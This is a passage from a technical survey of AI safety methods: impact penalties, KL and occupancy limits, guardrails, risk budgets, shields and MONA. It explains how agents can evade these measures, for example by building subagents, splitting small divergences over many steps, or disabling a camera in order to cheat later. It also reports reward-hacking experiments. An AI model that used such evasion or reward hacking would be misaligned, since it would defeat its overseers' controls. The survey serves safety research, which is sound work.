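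Suppose the agent in the grid can disable its own ability to turn while walking. It can then take the short corridor itself. It can't step onto the red button as it passes, so its attainable R doesn't rise and a rule against gaining power doesn't penalize it. A rule against losing power would penalize it for disabling its ability to turn. Subagents are useful for evasion because they allow much finer control over which abilities the agent keeps.

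This makes it harder to fix the problem by detecting subagents. Even a perfect detector would miss an agent that modifies its own body or program, or shuts itself in a room, so that its measured power stays low while it does what the designer wanted to prevent.

### Turner's repairs to AUP

Turner revised AUP in 2020 with a superintelligent agent in mind. He relied on his *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, that the best plans for badly specified goals tend to cause catastrophes because they involve seeking power. If the conjecture is true, a penalty on gaining power could prevent catastrophes without any information about human values.

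Turner started with a single auxiliary reward that gives the agent 1 point for each step it stays on. This tracks power fairly well, because taking over the world or avoiding deactivation would greatly improve the agent's ability to stay on. But the agent could build a machine that monitors it and, if it starts trying to survive, holds its chances of survival to their original level. Its measured ability to survive would then stay the same however much power it gained for other purposes. Turner made four changes in response.

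**Use the main reward as the auxiliary reward.** An agent seeks power in order to get more of its main reward R, so Turner penalized changes in its ability to get R:

penalty = λ × |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)| / Q_R(s, ∅)

The agent's actual score is R minus the penalty, so its best possible score is never higher than the most R it could get. A machine that limited how much R the agent could get would also limit its score, so the agent would seem to have no reason to build one.

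Q_R(s, a) includes the reward for the current step, so the formula penalizes the agent for earning anything. Turner therefore ignored the immediate reward and compared only F(a), the reward the agent could expect from the next step onwards after taking action a. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this removes the penalty on immediate reward, so it is safe only if the agent can safely maximize R one step at a time.

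To keep the penalty from shrinking as the agent becomes more powerful, Turner changed its scale, dividing by V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅) instead, where V_R(s) is the most R the agent could expect from the current state. This difference is how much R the agent would lose by wasting one step. If the values in the earlier off-switch example (250 for disabling the switch now, 249 for waiting a step) were values of the main reward, the old penalty would be λ/249 and the new one about λ.

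**Penalize only gains.** A cautious agent often makes itself less able to maximize R, and Turner didn't want to penalize it for that. The final formula is

penalty = λ × max(F(a) − F(∅), 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

If doing nothing is already the best action, the denominator is zero and the agent simply does nothing.

Turner tested the new formula on the small off-switch grid world. The original formula let the agent disable the switch and finish the level for λ up to 1, while the new one did so only up to 0.125. He left open whether the new formula would produce mild behaviour in richer environments.

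A side effect of the new scale is that slight and enormous gains in power can have almost the same penalty. If immediate rewards are negligible, the best available action always has a penalty of about λ, whether it raises the agent's prospects from 249 to 250 or from 1 to 250. Ten successive gains have a total penalty of about 10λ if each comes from the best available action, while a single jump to the same level has a penalty of about λ. The agent therefore does better to gain power all at once, whereas under the original scale it does better to gain power gradually.

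This version still has no penalty for the no-op, so an agent can still do nothing once it has built a subagent, and Armstrong's building schedule still applies. Turner accepted that the problem had survived all his other improvements, which suggested that it was harder than the rest. But he pointed out that people had declared AUP doomed several times before over design choices that turned out to be fixable, and said he would be surprised if this one couldn't be fixed. He was less optimistic in a later comment, where he said there was somewhat more likely than not no clean solution, though he hadn't thought very hard about one.

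### Krakovna's and Shah's objections

Krakovna thought using the agent's own reward as the auxiliary reward was a bad idea, and said so publicly so that people wouldn't think the field agreed on it. Random auxiliary rewards cover many of the outcomes people care about, but the agent's own reward usually doesn't, which is why designers want an impact penalty.

She gave the example of an AI that earns its reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escapes and causes a pandemic, the AI may not get better at designing viruses, so it would not be penalized. It would be penalized for reading a biology textbook, because that would make it better at designing them. She also doubted the catastrophic convergence conjecture, because pandemics and accidental nuclear wars don't require anyone to take over the world.

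She also worried that the formula sets the reward and the penalty directly against each other. Depending on λ, the agent might do nothing or just maximize its reward. She proposed an environment where an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do the same while taking over the world, or do nothing. Turner would have to show that some value of λ made the agent choose the first option, rather than just switch between the other two.

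Turner answered that he was trying to solve a different problem. He argued that a very intelligent agent would avoid breaking vases for as long as people had power over it, so the main danger was that it would seek power. Random auxiliary rewards weren't safe with such an agent either, since it could build a device that kept their attainable values constant. He agreed that his new version was wildly inappropriate for SafeLife, a set of game levels for testing side effects. AUP with a separate auxiliary reward had often scored about 50% higher on the main task there than the same learning algorithm without AUP. He also conceded that critics had given good arguments against his equations.

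Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that the change removed AUP's main advantage. An auxiliary reward is a good proxy for power because the agent isn't already pursuing it. If the agent acquires money or tools, it becomes better able to achieve a goal it had been neglecting, which increases the penalty. But in a predictable world, a perfect planner knows from the start how much of the main reward it will get, so following its plan never changes that expectation. The agent is penalized only because AUP compares its action with wasting a step. Shah thought this was close in spirit to satisficing or quantilization, and preferred those because they are simpler.

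Shah also questioned whether an agent can optimize for something without becoming more able to optimize for it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who must make as many paperclips as possible this month but will be fired for upgrading the machines or increasing capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the workers stay longer, or switch to a steel that caused fewer defects. Turner called these good questions but still thought the example pointed to a workable idea. Without answers to these questions, a designer can't tell which actions the penalty should cover.

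### Measures since 2022

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) treated side effects as a problem of uncertainty, in which the agent starts with a proxy reward and learns its true objective only later. They showed that the best plan balances the proxy reward against the agent's ability to achieve a range of future tasks. This gives the agent a reason to keep its options open, the kind of incentive that still works when the agent can create subagents. However, it also seems to reward the agent for gaining abilities, including by building an obedient subagent.

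No paper since 2023 seems to claim that its impact measure solves the subagent problem, though one could easily have gone unnoticed. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline, partly because it ensures that doing nothing has no penalty, the property that Armstrong's construction exploits. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces AUP's attainable values with any scoring function the designer chooses. A designer could then score the state of the world, but a subagent could still evade the penalty if each comparison started from the current step.

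*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures a bystander's power instead of the acting agent's. It uses *empowerment*, which is roughly how much influence someone's choices have over their own future, and counts a reduction in the bystander's empowerment as a harm. An agent can't hide such a reduction by restricting its own abilities. Damage done by a subagent would also count if the bystander's empowerment were compared with what it would have been had the agent never acted. The designer would still have to decide whose power to measure, and the agent could harm anyone left out.

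## Small departures from a base policy that add up, 2024 to 2026

Designers who limit how far an agent departs from a base policy don't have to decide whose power to measure. Chatbot developers already use such a limit in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good replies. The base policy is a language model that has learned to imitate human writing, and each action is a *token*, a word or part of a word. Training maximizes

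proxy reward − λ × KL divergence from the base policy

where λ sets the strictness. Write π(a) for the probability that the agent takes action a, and β(a) for the probability that the base policy takes it. The divergence for one choice is

KL = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the base policy takes an action 1% of the time and the agent takes it 2% of the time, the divergence is 0.02 × log 2 + 0.98 × log(0.98/0.99), or about 0.004 nats. If the agent sometimes takes an action that the base policy never takes, the divergence is infinite.

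### From one step to the whole run

The divergence of a whole run equals the expected sum of the divergences at its steps, because the probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities at each step, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule for language models.

An agent that may depart from the base policy by 0.01 nats at each step can depart by 10 nats over 1,000 steps. Making an event certain takes at least log(1/p) nats, where p is the event's probability under the base policy. An agent reaches this minimum by acting as the base policy does in the runs where the event happens. For p = 0.00005, the minimum is 9.9 nats, so 10 nats are enough. Over 10,000 steps, the same per-step limit allows 100 nats, which is enough to guarantee an event with a probability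 of about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

The per-step cap also limits how the agent can distribute its total divergence from the base policy. Suppose the base policy goes left or right with equal probability at each of 1,000 steps, and something bad happens if it goes left at least 562 times. Under the base policy, the probability of this is about 0.00005. An agent limited to 0.01 nats per step can go left 57% of the time, which raises the probability to about 70%. If it could distribute the same total of 10 nats freely across the steps, it could make the event certain. In both cases, no single choice would look unusual to someone who saw only that choice.

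Even a small total KL divergence can allow rare disasters to become much more likely, because it limits only an average. With a limit of 1 nat, an agent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to about 6% by behaving normally in most runs and very abnormally in a few. A quantilizer that departs from the base policy by the same 1 nat can make the event at most 2.7 times as likely.

Like quantilizing complete policies, a whole-run budget also covers helpers, but starting a helper uses less of the budget if the base policy starts it more often. If one run in 100 under the base policy starts a program that would do some particular harm, the agent needs only 4.6 nats to make starting that program certain.

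### Slightly too little insulin

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compared limits on actions with limits on the occupancy measure, which describes how a policy divides its time among situations or among pairs of situation and action. They say an agent is hacking its reward if optimizing the proxy earns it less true reward than the base policy gets.

One of their five tasks is a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the agent decides how much insulin to give. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, but the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. A policy can stay close to the base policy at every dose while being a little more likely to give slightly less insulin. Over time, the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The limit on actions does not measure this drift, because it compares the two policies' doses only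 at the glucose level the agent has already caused.

Without a limit, agents fail in more obvious ways on the other tasks. In a traffic simulator, the proxy is the average speed of all cars, and the agent parks a car on a highway on-ramp so that highway traffic can speed past. In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits some political downsides. A robot in a grid world gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The fifth task is training a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one serving as the true reward.

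The team trained each version with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands for traffic and glucose:

| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
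| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

The occupancy column uses pairs of situation and action. For the chatbot, the two kinds of limit coincide, so the last two limits differ only in the measure of divergence, KL or χ². In glucose control, the limit on actions prevented the disaster but brought no improvement over the base policy, while the occupancy limit gave 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the occupancy limit gave only 11%. A version based on situations alone did somewhat better there, at −10.68.

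Most of the gain in glucose control came from limiting occupancy instead of actions, and little came from using χ² instead of KL. A KL limit on occupancy scored −48.9, while a χ² limit on actions scored −74.8.

These results are for the best λ the team tried, which a designer couldn't have identified without knowing the true reward. With the occupancy limit, a λ five times larger than the best one reduced the glucose score to −113.3, and one 20 times smaller reduced it to −164.0. None of the 14 values of λ for the KL limit on actions beat the base policy. However, even the strictest scored −88.6, worse than the policy it was supposed to stay close to, so imperfect training may account for part of the gap.

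In these experiments, ordinary training produced small shifts that raised the proxy reward, and their effects accumulated. None of the experiments shows an agent splitting an action on purpose, so a designer who looks only for an intention to evade the limit could miss the accumulated effect.

### What an occupancy limit guarantees

The theorem behind the occupancy limit assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r, greater than zero, over the situations and actions that the base policy encounters. Measure each reward in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

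true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here μ is the occupancy measure, which measures how often a policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. χ² is the average of μ_agent/μ_base − 1, weighted by μ_agent. Kosoy's formula for quantilal control instead penalizes the largest ratio μ_agent/μ_base.

For example, if r is 0.8, then √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If the agent raises the proxy reward by 0.4 standard deviations with a χ² of 0.25, the true reward must rise by at least (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.125. If it raises the proxy by 0.5 but χ² is 1, the bound is −0.125, so the true reward may have fallen.

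The proof divides the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an agent can gain at most that standard deviation times √χ² from the remainder. Any proxy gain beyond this must come with a gain in true reward.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find such a gain. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves on the base policy in both the proxy and the true reward, but the bound is zero or less for every policy. The designer also has to know r, which requires checking the proxy against the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

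In practice, nobody can calculate a complex agent's occupancy measure directly, so the team trained a second network to tell the agent's runs from the base policy's and used its output to estimate the ratio μ_agent/μ_base. They subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the agent went too often compared with the base policy. The estimate was accurate in the glucose task, where they could check it.

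Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak, because the method optimizes one fixed proxy. They calculate the worst true reward that is still consistent with the correlation and train the agent against that. Their bound, in the same units, is

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the first example above, this guarantees 0.14 instead of 0.125. Their agents also had better worst-case rewards in all five test environments.

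Neither theorem applies if the agent does something that the base policy never does. The correlation then gives no information about the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad. Both methods therefore steer agents away from new ideas, including good ones.

### Doubling a 1% chance

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that a penalty on the average divergence between action probabilities can't give such a guarantee. Their theorem covers KL, χ² and every other measure in the same mathematical family, however strict the penalty is. The proof uses a world with four states. The proxy agrees with the true reward in the first two, which makes it look trustworthy overall, and the agent can't leave them. In the third state, the true reward is +1 and the proxy is −1, and in the fourth these values are swapped. The agent can move from the third state to the fourth but not back.

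Suppose the base policy leaves the third state with a probability of 1% at each step, and the agent raises this to 2%. As calculated above, the divergence is only about 0.004 nats per step in that state and zero elsewhere. But the agent now leaves twice as soon. With a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy divides its time equally between the third state and the bad state, while the agent spends about two thirds of its time in the bad state. The proxy reward rises by as much as the true reward falls.

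If a designer makes the penalty strict enough to prevent this, the same problem returns in a longer task. Suppose the base policy leaves with a probability of 0.1% and the agent with 0.2%, and future rewards are discounted ten times more slowly. The divergence at each step falls to about 0.0004 nats, but the shares of time hardly change, so the damage hardly changes either. However strict the penalty, the gain in proxy reward will exceed it in a long enough task.

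An occupancy limit detects the damage at any length because it compares occupancies of one half and two thirds. With the theorem's recommended λ, its penalty in this example is always larger than the proxy gain.

The proof is about the average divergence per step, but the total need not change with the length of the task. An agent that starts in the third state stays there for about 50 steps in the shorter task and 500 in the longer one, but the total is about 0.2 nats in both. More generally, the KL divergence between two occupancy measures can't exceed the discounted sum of the divergences at each step, because seeing a run up to a random moment gives at least as much evidence about which policy produced it as seeing only that moment. A cap on the total would therefore limit where the agent spends its time, but it wouldn't provide the limit on χ² that the guarantee above needs.

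### Long replies and many turns

For a chatbot that answers one prompt and stops, limiting how far its actions diverge from the base policy's is equivalent to limiting how far its occupancy measure does. The chatbot can't influence which prompt it gets, so its occupancy measure can differ from the base policy's only through the reply. The equivalence also holds for KL divergence if each token counts as a separate action. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given partial reply, so the divergences at each token add up to the divergence between the occupancy measures.

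Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two to differ once developers trained language models on multi-turn conversations or with tools. An agent that edits files or asks a user questions affects what it sees next, as the insulin controller does.

Long replies have already caused a related problem in training. Developers usually limit how far each update moves a model from the version that wrote the current batch of training replies. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that ignoring individual tokens where the two versions disagree too much doesn't restore the theoretical guarantee of improvement, because the versions remain just as far apart and the error accumulates over the reply. The paper's method therefore leaves out the whole reply.

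*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that using the same threshold for every token is too loose for long replies, because an early token affects everything after it. Its method is stricter with early tokens and gives each reply a cumulative budget, which works like a whole-run limit applied to a single reply.

Both methods are meant to keep training stable. They compare the model with a recent version of itself, and that version changes as training goes on. Even if every update stays within its limit, a thousand updates can take the model far from the one people originally trusted.

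### When the hack is closer than the improvement

An occupancy limit can separate good behaviour from bad only if the bad behaviour departs far enough from the base policy. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether it does in four grid worlds. In each, they compared a good policy trained on the true reward, a hacking policy trained on the proxy, and a cautious policy that had stopped learning, which served as the base. They then checked whether any λ would make the good policy score higher than the other two.

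In a made-up example, the cautious policy earns a proxy reward of 10, the good policy earns 14 at a distance of 4 from the cautious one, and the hack earns 30 at a distance of 5. If the penalty is λ per unit of distance, the good policy beats the cautious one only if 14 − 4λ > 10, so λ must be below 1. It beats the hack only if 14 − 4λ > 30 − 5λ, so λ must be above 16, and no value meets both conditions. If the hack were at a distance of 30, the good policy would beat both for any λ between 0.62 and 1.

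The team trained the policies with ten random seeds. The table shows how often a suitable λ existed:

| How the policies choose actions | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, favouring higher-valued actions | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| At random, favouring higher-valued actions | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest-valued action, with 5% random choices | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
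| Highest-valued action, with 5% random choices | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the 16 cases, no seed had a suitable λ. In Rocks and Diamonds, for example, diamonds are worth 1 point and rocks −1, but a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10. This false reward is so large that a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also rules out the good policy.

Opryshko and colleagues tested three finished policies. They didn't train an agent under the penalty, which might have found a fourth policy that was better than the cautious one and still honest. The result also depends heavily on the base policy. The occupancy limit worked very well in the tomato world that Laidlaw's team used, but their base policy was already close to the behaviour they wanted, because it was trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added.

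Opryshko's team instead proposes checking each new piece of experience before the agent learns from it. The system predicts how the agent would behave after many training steps with and without that experience, and discards the experience if it would make the agent worse by the agent's current standards. The method needs some initial data free of hacking. A version that looked only one training step ahead did not reliably prevent hacking, because a single step hardly changes the agent's behaviour. By the time the behaviour had changed, the agent's standards had changed too. A check on single training steps can therefore fail for the same reason as a check on single actions.

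### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

All of these limits assume that the base policy is safe. A language model's base policy is a learned imitation of people, and Cohen and colleagues argue that with such a base policy, even a small limit on total departure from it over a whole run may fail to restrain a capable agent.

Part of the problem is that an agent can have a small KL divergence from an imitator that closely matches people, yet a large one from the people themselves. If the imitator gives even a small probability to an action that people never take, an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people. Training makes the imitator give reasonable probabilities to what people do, but doesn't ensure that it gives tiny probabilities to everything they wouldn't do.

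The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the human data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any explanation of how people behave. It has a twin that agrees with it until some event E happens, and from then on searches for the plan with the highest proxy reward and carries it out.
2. The twin needs a longer program, because it has to describe E, the reward and the search. If this takes Δ extra bits, the twin starts with about 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
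3. As long as E has never happened, both explanations fit the data equally well, so more data doesn't reduce the twin's relative weight.
4. When E happens for the first time, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least about 2^−Δ to reward-maximizing behaviour. The agent can adopt that behaviour for a total of about 0.7 × Δ nats.

If Δ were 20 bits, the switch would take about 14 nats, whether the agent had ten steps left or ten million. The agent only has to wait for something simple that has never happened before. The simplest such event becomes more complex as the training data grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

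The team assumes, rather than proves, that the reward-maximizing plan is harmful. They support this assumption with earlier work on agents that gain reward by taking control of how people supply it. The imitator in the theorem is impossible to build, and a real language model may give much less weight to strange explanations than the imitator does.

Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance doesn't necessarily help. *Total variation* measures how much probability the agent's policy shifts from some outcomes to others, compared with the base policy. With a limit of 5%, the agent could take a catastrophic action 5% of the time even if the base policy never took it. A limit on KL divergence would prevent this, because it rules out any action the base policy never takes.

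### Silence for 20 nats

To test whether a real imitator has this weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral, then close to the state of the art, wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy. A second model rated how positive the student's replies were, and the agent earned more reward for more positive replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1.

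The team first tried the usual penalty for each token, but couldn't find a strength that worked. A weaker penalty was too small to matter once the agent discovered a sufficiently rewarding strategy, and a stronger one kept the agent from learning at all. The team instead gave the agent a fixed budget of 256 tokens for the whole conversation.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student responded with silence. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After several silences, the base model assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of it on the same strategy and partly succeeded.

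A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The team doubted that, in even one of 22,000 real conversations, a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you". So the agent had probably departed from real teachers by more than 10 nats while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

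When the team lengthened the conversations but kept the total budget fixed, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the agent with 10 nats and rose for the agent with 20, even though the average divergence per token fell. The team therefore advises developers to consider total divergence instead of divergence per token.

A cap on each token would have restricted this agent differently. Ten nats spread evenly over 256 tokens is about 0.04 nats per token, too little to force an unlikely silence at the start. The agent might still have reached silence gradually, but the team didn't test this. A designer has reason to use both limits, since a per-step cap restricts sudden changes and a total budget restricts slow ones.

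The evidence comes from six trained agents, three for each budget, after the team discarded a seventh that had learned too little. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to that of the 10-nat agents in 85% of comparisons, and to that of the 20-nat agents in 89%. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch an imitator to a simple, inhuman pattern with low total divergence. It doesn't show that the most rewarding plans are generally simple, as the theorem requires, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

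### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose fixing this with a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the human data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and no agent with a finite budget can take it.

The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a person for help. As long as the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. An agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator then also stays within 10 nats of the people, even in unfamiliar situations. It could still do, in every run, something that people do once in 22,000 runs, so the designer needs to know how dangerous people's rarest behaviour is.

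The agent may also need help for a long time. In theory, the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum, so the probability falls towards zero. But it can fall so slowly that the number of requests keeps growing forever.

Nobody has yet found a practical way to build this imitator. The team suggests a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of explanations. They are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every explanation that matters.

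## Plans whose every step passes a check, 2024 to 2026

A designer can apply the same pessimism to a guardrail, a program that blocks any action whose estimated risk of harm is above a threshold. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out when a designer can rely on such estimates.

### What the bound on each action covers

The guardrail keeps a set of theories about how the world works and updates the probability of each as data comes in. The theories may give different estimates of how dangerous an action is, so the guardrail uses the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible. It ranks the theories by probability and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

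Suppose four theories have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and the chance of harm from an action under each is 0.1%, 0.5%, 4% and 50%, respectively. If α is 0.05, the first three theories are plausible and the guardrail uses 4%, the highest of their estimates. With a threshold of 2%, it would block the action, whereas a guardrail that used the weighted average of all four estimates, 1.1%, would allow it.

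The main theorem assumes that one of the theories is true and that it had some probability P* before any data came in. If α is less than δ × P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest estimate from a plausible theory

for every action the agent might consider, at every step. The data points don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's choices affect what it observes. But a small P* makes the guardrail very cautious. If P* is one in a million and the designer wants 99% confidence, α has to be below one in 100 million, so even very improbable theories can block an action.

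The confidence level covers the whole run, but the bound applies to one action at a time. With a 1% threshold, the guardrail can assess every action's risk correctly and still allow the 100 independent 1% risks in the earlier example, which together gave a 63% chance of harm.

In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, actions that each passed a guardrail's check could still add up to a high risk. Their agent played a simulated slot machine with ten arms for up to 25 rounds, and the machine exploded if a payout was too high. One guardrail was given the true probability of an explosion, which it would not normally have. It prevented nearly all explosions when the threshold for allowed risk was low, but they were common when the threshold was 10%. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 rounds would be about 93%.

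The guardrail based on the main theorem blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, so the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

A designer could define harm to include damage that occurs long after the action, but the theories would then also have to predict what the agent will do in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to calculate the bound for realistic world models, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimator.

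### Spending down a total allowance

A designer can instead set a total risk allowance for the whole run and subtract the risk of each action from it. The table compares a limit of 1% per step with a total allowance of 3%:

| Plan | Risk over the whole task | 1% limit per step | 3% total allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps with a 0.5% risk each | 39% | allows it | stops it after six steps |
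| 99 harmless steps and one with a 2% risk | 2% | blocks the risky step | allows it |
| 100 steps with a 0.01% risk each | 1% | allows it | allows it |

The allowance works because the probability of at least one harmful event never exceeds the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. *RECREG* (2026) uses this fact to prove that if the risk limits for all the steps add up to at most ε, the agent stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof assumes the agent has a backup policy that meets the overall limit from every starting situation.

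In a run with no fixed end, the limits have to shrink. For example, a designer could divide 3% into 1.5% for the first step, 0.75% for the second, and so on. The eleventh step would then get only about 0.0015%, and the agent would soon have to rely almost entirely on its backup policy.

With an allowance for total risk, Bengio and colleagues' bound also limits the risk of the whole run. If the agent stops before its upper estimates of each step's risk add up to more than 1%, and there is a 99% probability that all the estimates are valid, the total chance of harm is at most 2%. This requires the designer to assign every possible harm to some step.

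A check that looks several steps ahead can still let risk accumulate if it doesn't track the total. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a *shield*, a program that restricts an agent's actions. It normally allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for a set number of steps with a high enough probability. To keep the calculation manageable, it ignores the risk the agent has already taken. Suppose the shield requires 99% safety, and after each gamble with a 1% risk the agent could continue with no further risk. The shield allows each gamble because a safe continuation exists, even if the agent keeps gambling instead of following it. AUP's Q-values have a similar weakness, because they assume future behaviour that the agent need not follow.

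Other shields track the remaining allowance as part of the agent's situation. In *ProSh* (2025), each situation includes a budget for expected future cost. Without discounting, if an agent has a budget of 1% and takes an action that has no immediate cost and leads to two equally likely situations, it could assign 0.2% to one and 1.8% to the other, since these average 1%. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead records how safe the agent must be from now on. It proves that a policy following the shield is safe if it chooses each action using only the current situation and this required safety level.

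Even with a record of past risk, a shield may block a policy that is safe overall. Suppose the limit is 1%, and a policy tosses a coin, takes a 2% risk on heads and takes no risk on tails. Its total risk is 1%. But a shield that observes only heads and the proposed action can't distinguish this policy from one that also takes the risk on tails, whose total risk is 2%, so it must either block the safe policy or allow the unsafe one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can combine the strongest guarantees of safety and permissiveness. It presents an optimistic shield, which intervenes only once the agent has taken too much risk, and a pessimistic one, which intervenes until the agent has shown that it is safe enough.

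*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) gives language-model agents a risk budget. The system allows an action if its estimated risk is within the remaining budget, and ends the task afterwards if the action uses up the budget exactly. If the action would exceed the budget, the system rejects it and draws another from the model. Repeated draws can weaken the check, because each one is another chance to find an action whose risk the system underestimates.

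### Harm from a combination of steps

Adding up risks doesn't help if the guardrail scores every step as harmless. In an example from *SafetyDrift* (2026), an agent saves customer data to a working file, which is normal, and later sends an email that includes the raw data instead of a summary. A check that looks at each action separately would probably approve every one.

A check that takes the history into account could still catch the email, because sending a draft that contains private data is dangerous even though sending an email is ordinary. Bengio and colleagues' bound allows for this because its estimates can depend on everything the agent has observed. But the check may come too late if an earlier step has already made the harm unavoidable.

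*SafetyDrift* therefore tracks what data an agent has accessed, which tools it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It calculates the chance of an eventual violation from the probabilities of moving between these conditions. All the agents in its experiments eventually reached a violation if left unsupervised, though even a small constant risk makes a violation nearly certain over a long enough run. Only some types of task had a clear point of no return.

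*DreamGuard* (2026) separates an action's immediate danger from the risk built up over the run, and can pause the agent when the accumulated risk is high. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) gives the model a summary of the evidence from the whole run before it chooses its next action. To test such systems, *PASTABench* (2026) marks both the first visible sign of risk in a run and the point where continuing would cause irreversible harm.

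Two theoretical papers show why checking the parts of a system separately isn't enough. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a minimal case with three capabilities, in which a system that has the first two gains the third, which is forbidden. For example, an agent that can only read private files can't leak them, and neither can one that can only send email, but the two agents together can. The paper acknowledges that the counterexample is mathematically simple.

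*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that, in general, no list of approved agents can include two agents together exactly when the pair is safe. Suppose two agents hold matching halves of a dangerous program. Each is safe with a partner that holds half of some other program, so the list must include both, even though they are dangerous together. A designer could leave one of them off the list, but this would also rule out some safe pairs. Most of the paper's results about programs that run in pieces also apply to a single agent that completes the pieces one request at a time.

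### Removing the reward for preparation

A guardrail has to recognize a dangerous combination of steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose a training method that instead removes the agent's incentive to assemble one. They call it MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward. In *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward that depends on at least two of its steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might disable a camera so that it can cheat later.

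Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards such preparation because it chooses each action to maximize

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term with a forecast:

reward now + the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be

The overseer can be a person or another model. It judges the action without seeing its later results, and the agent gets no credit for rewards it earns at later steps.

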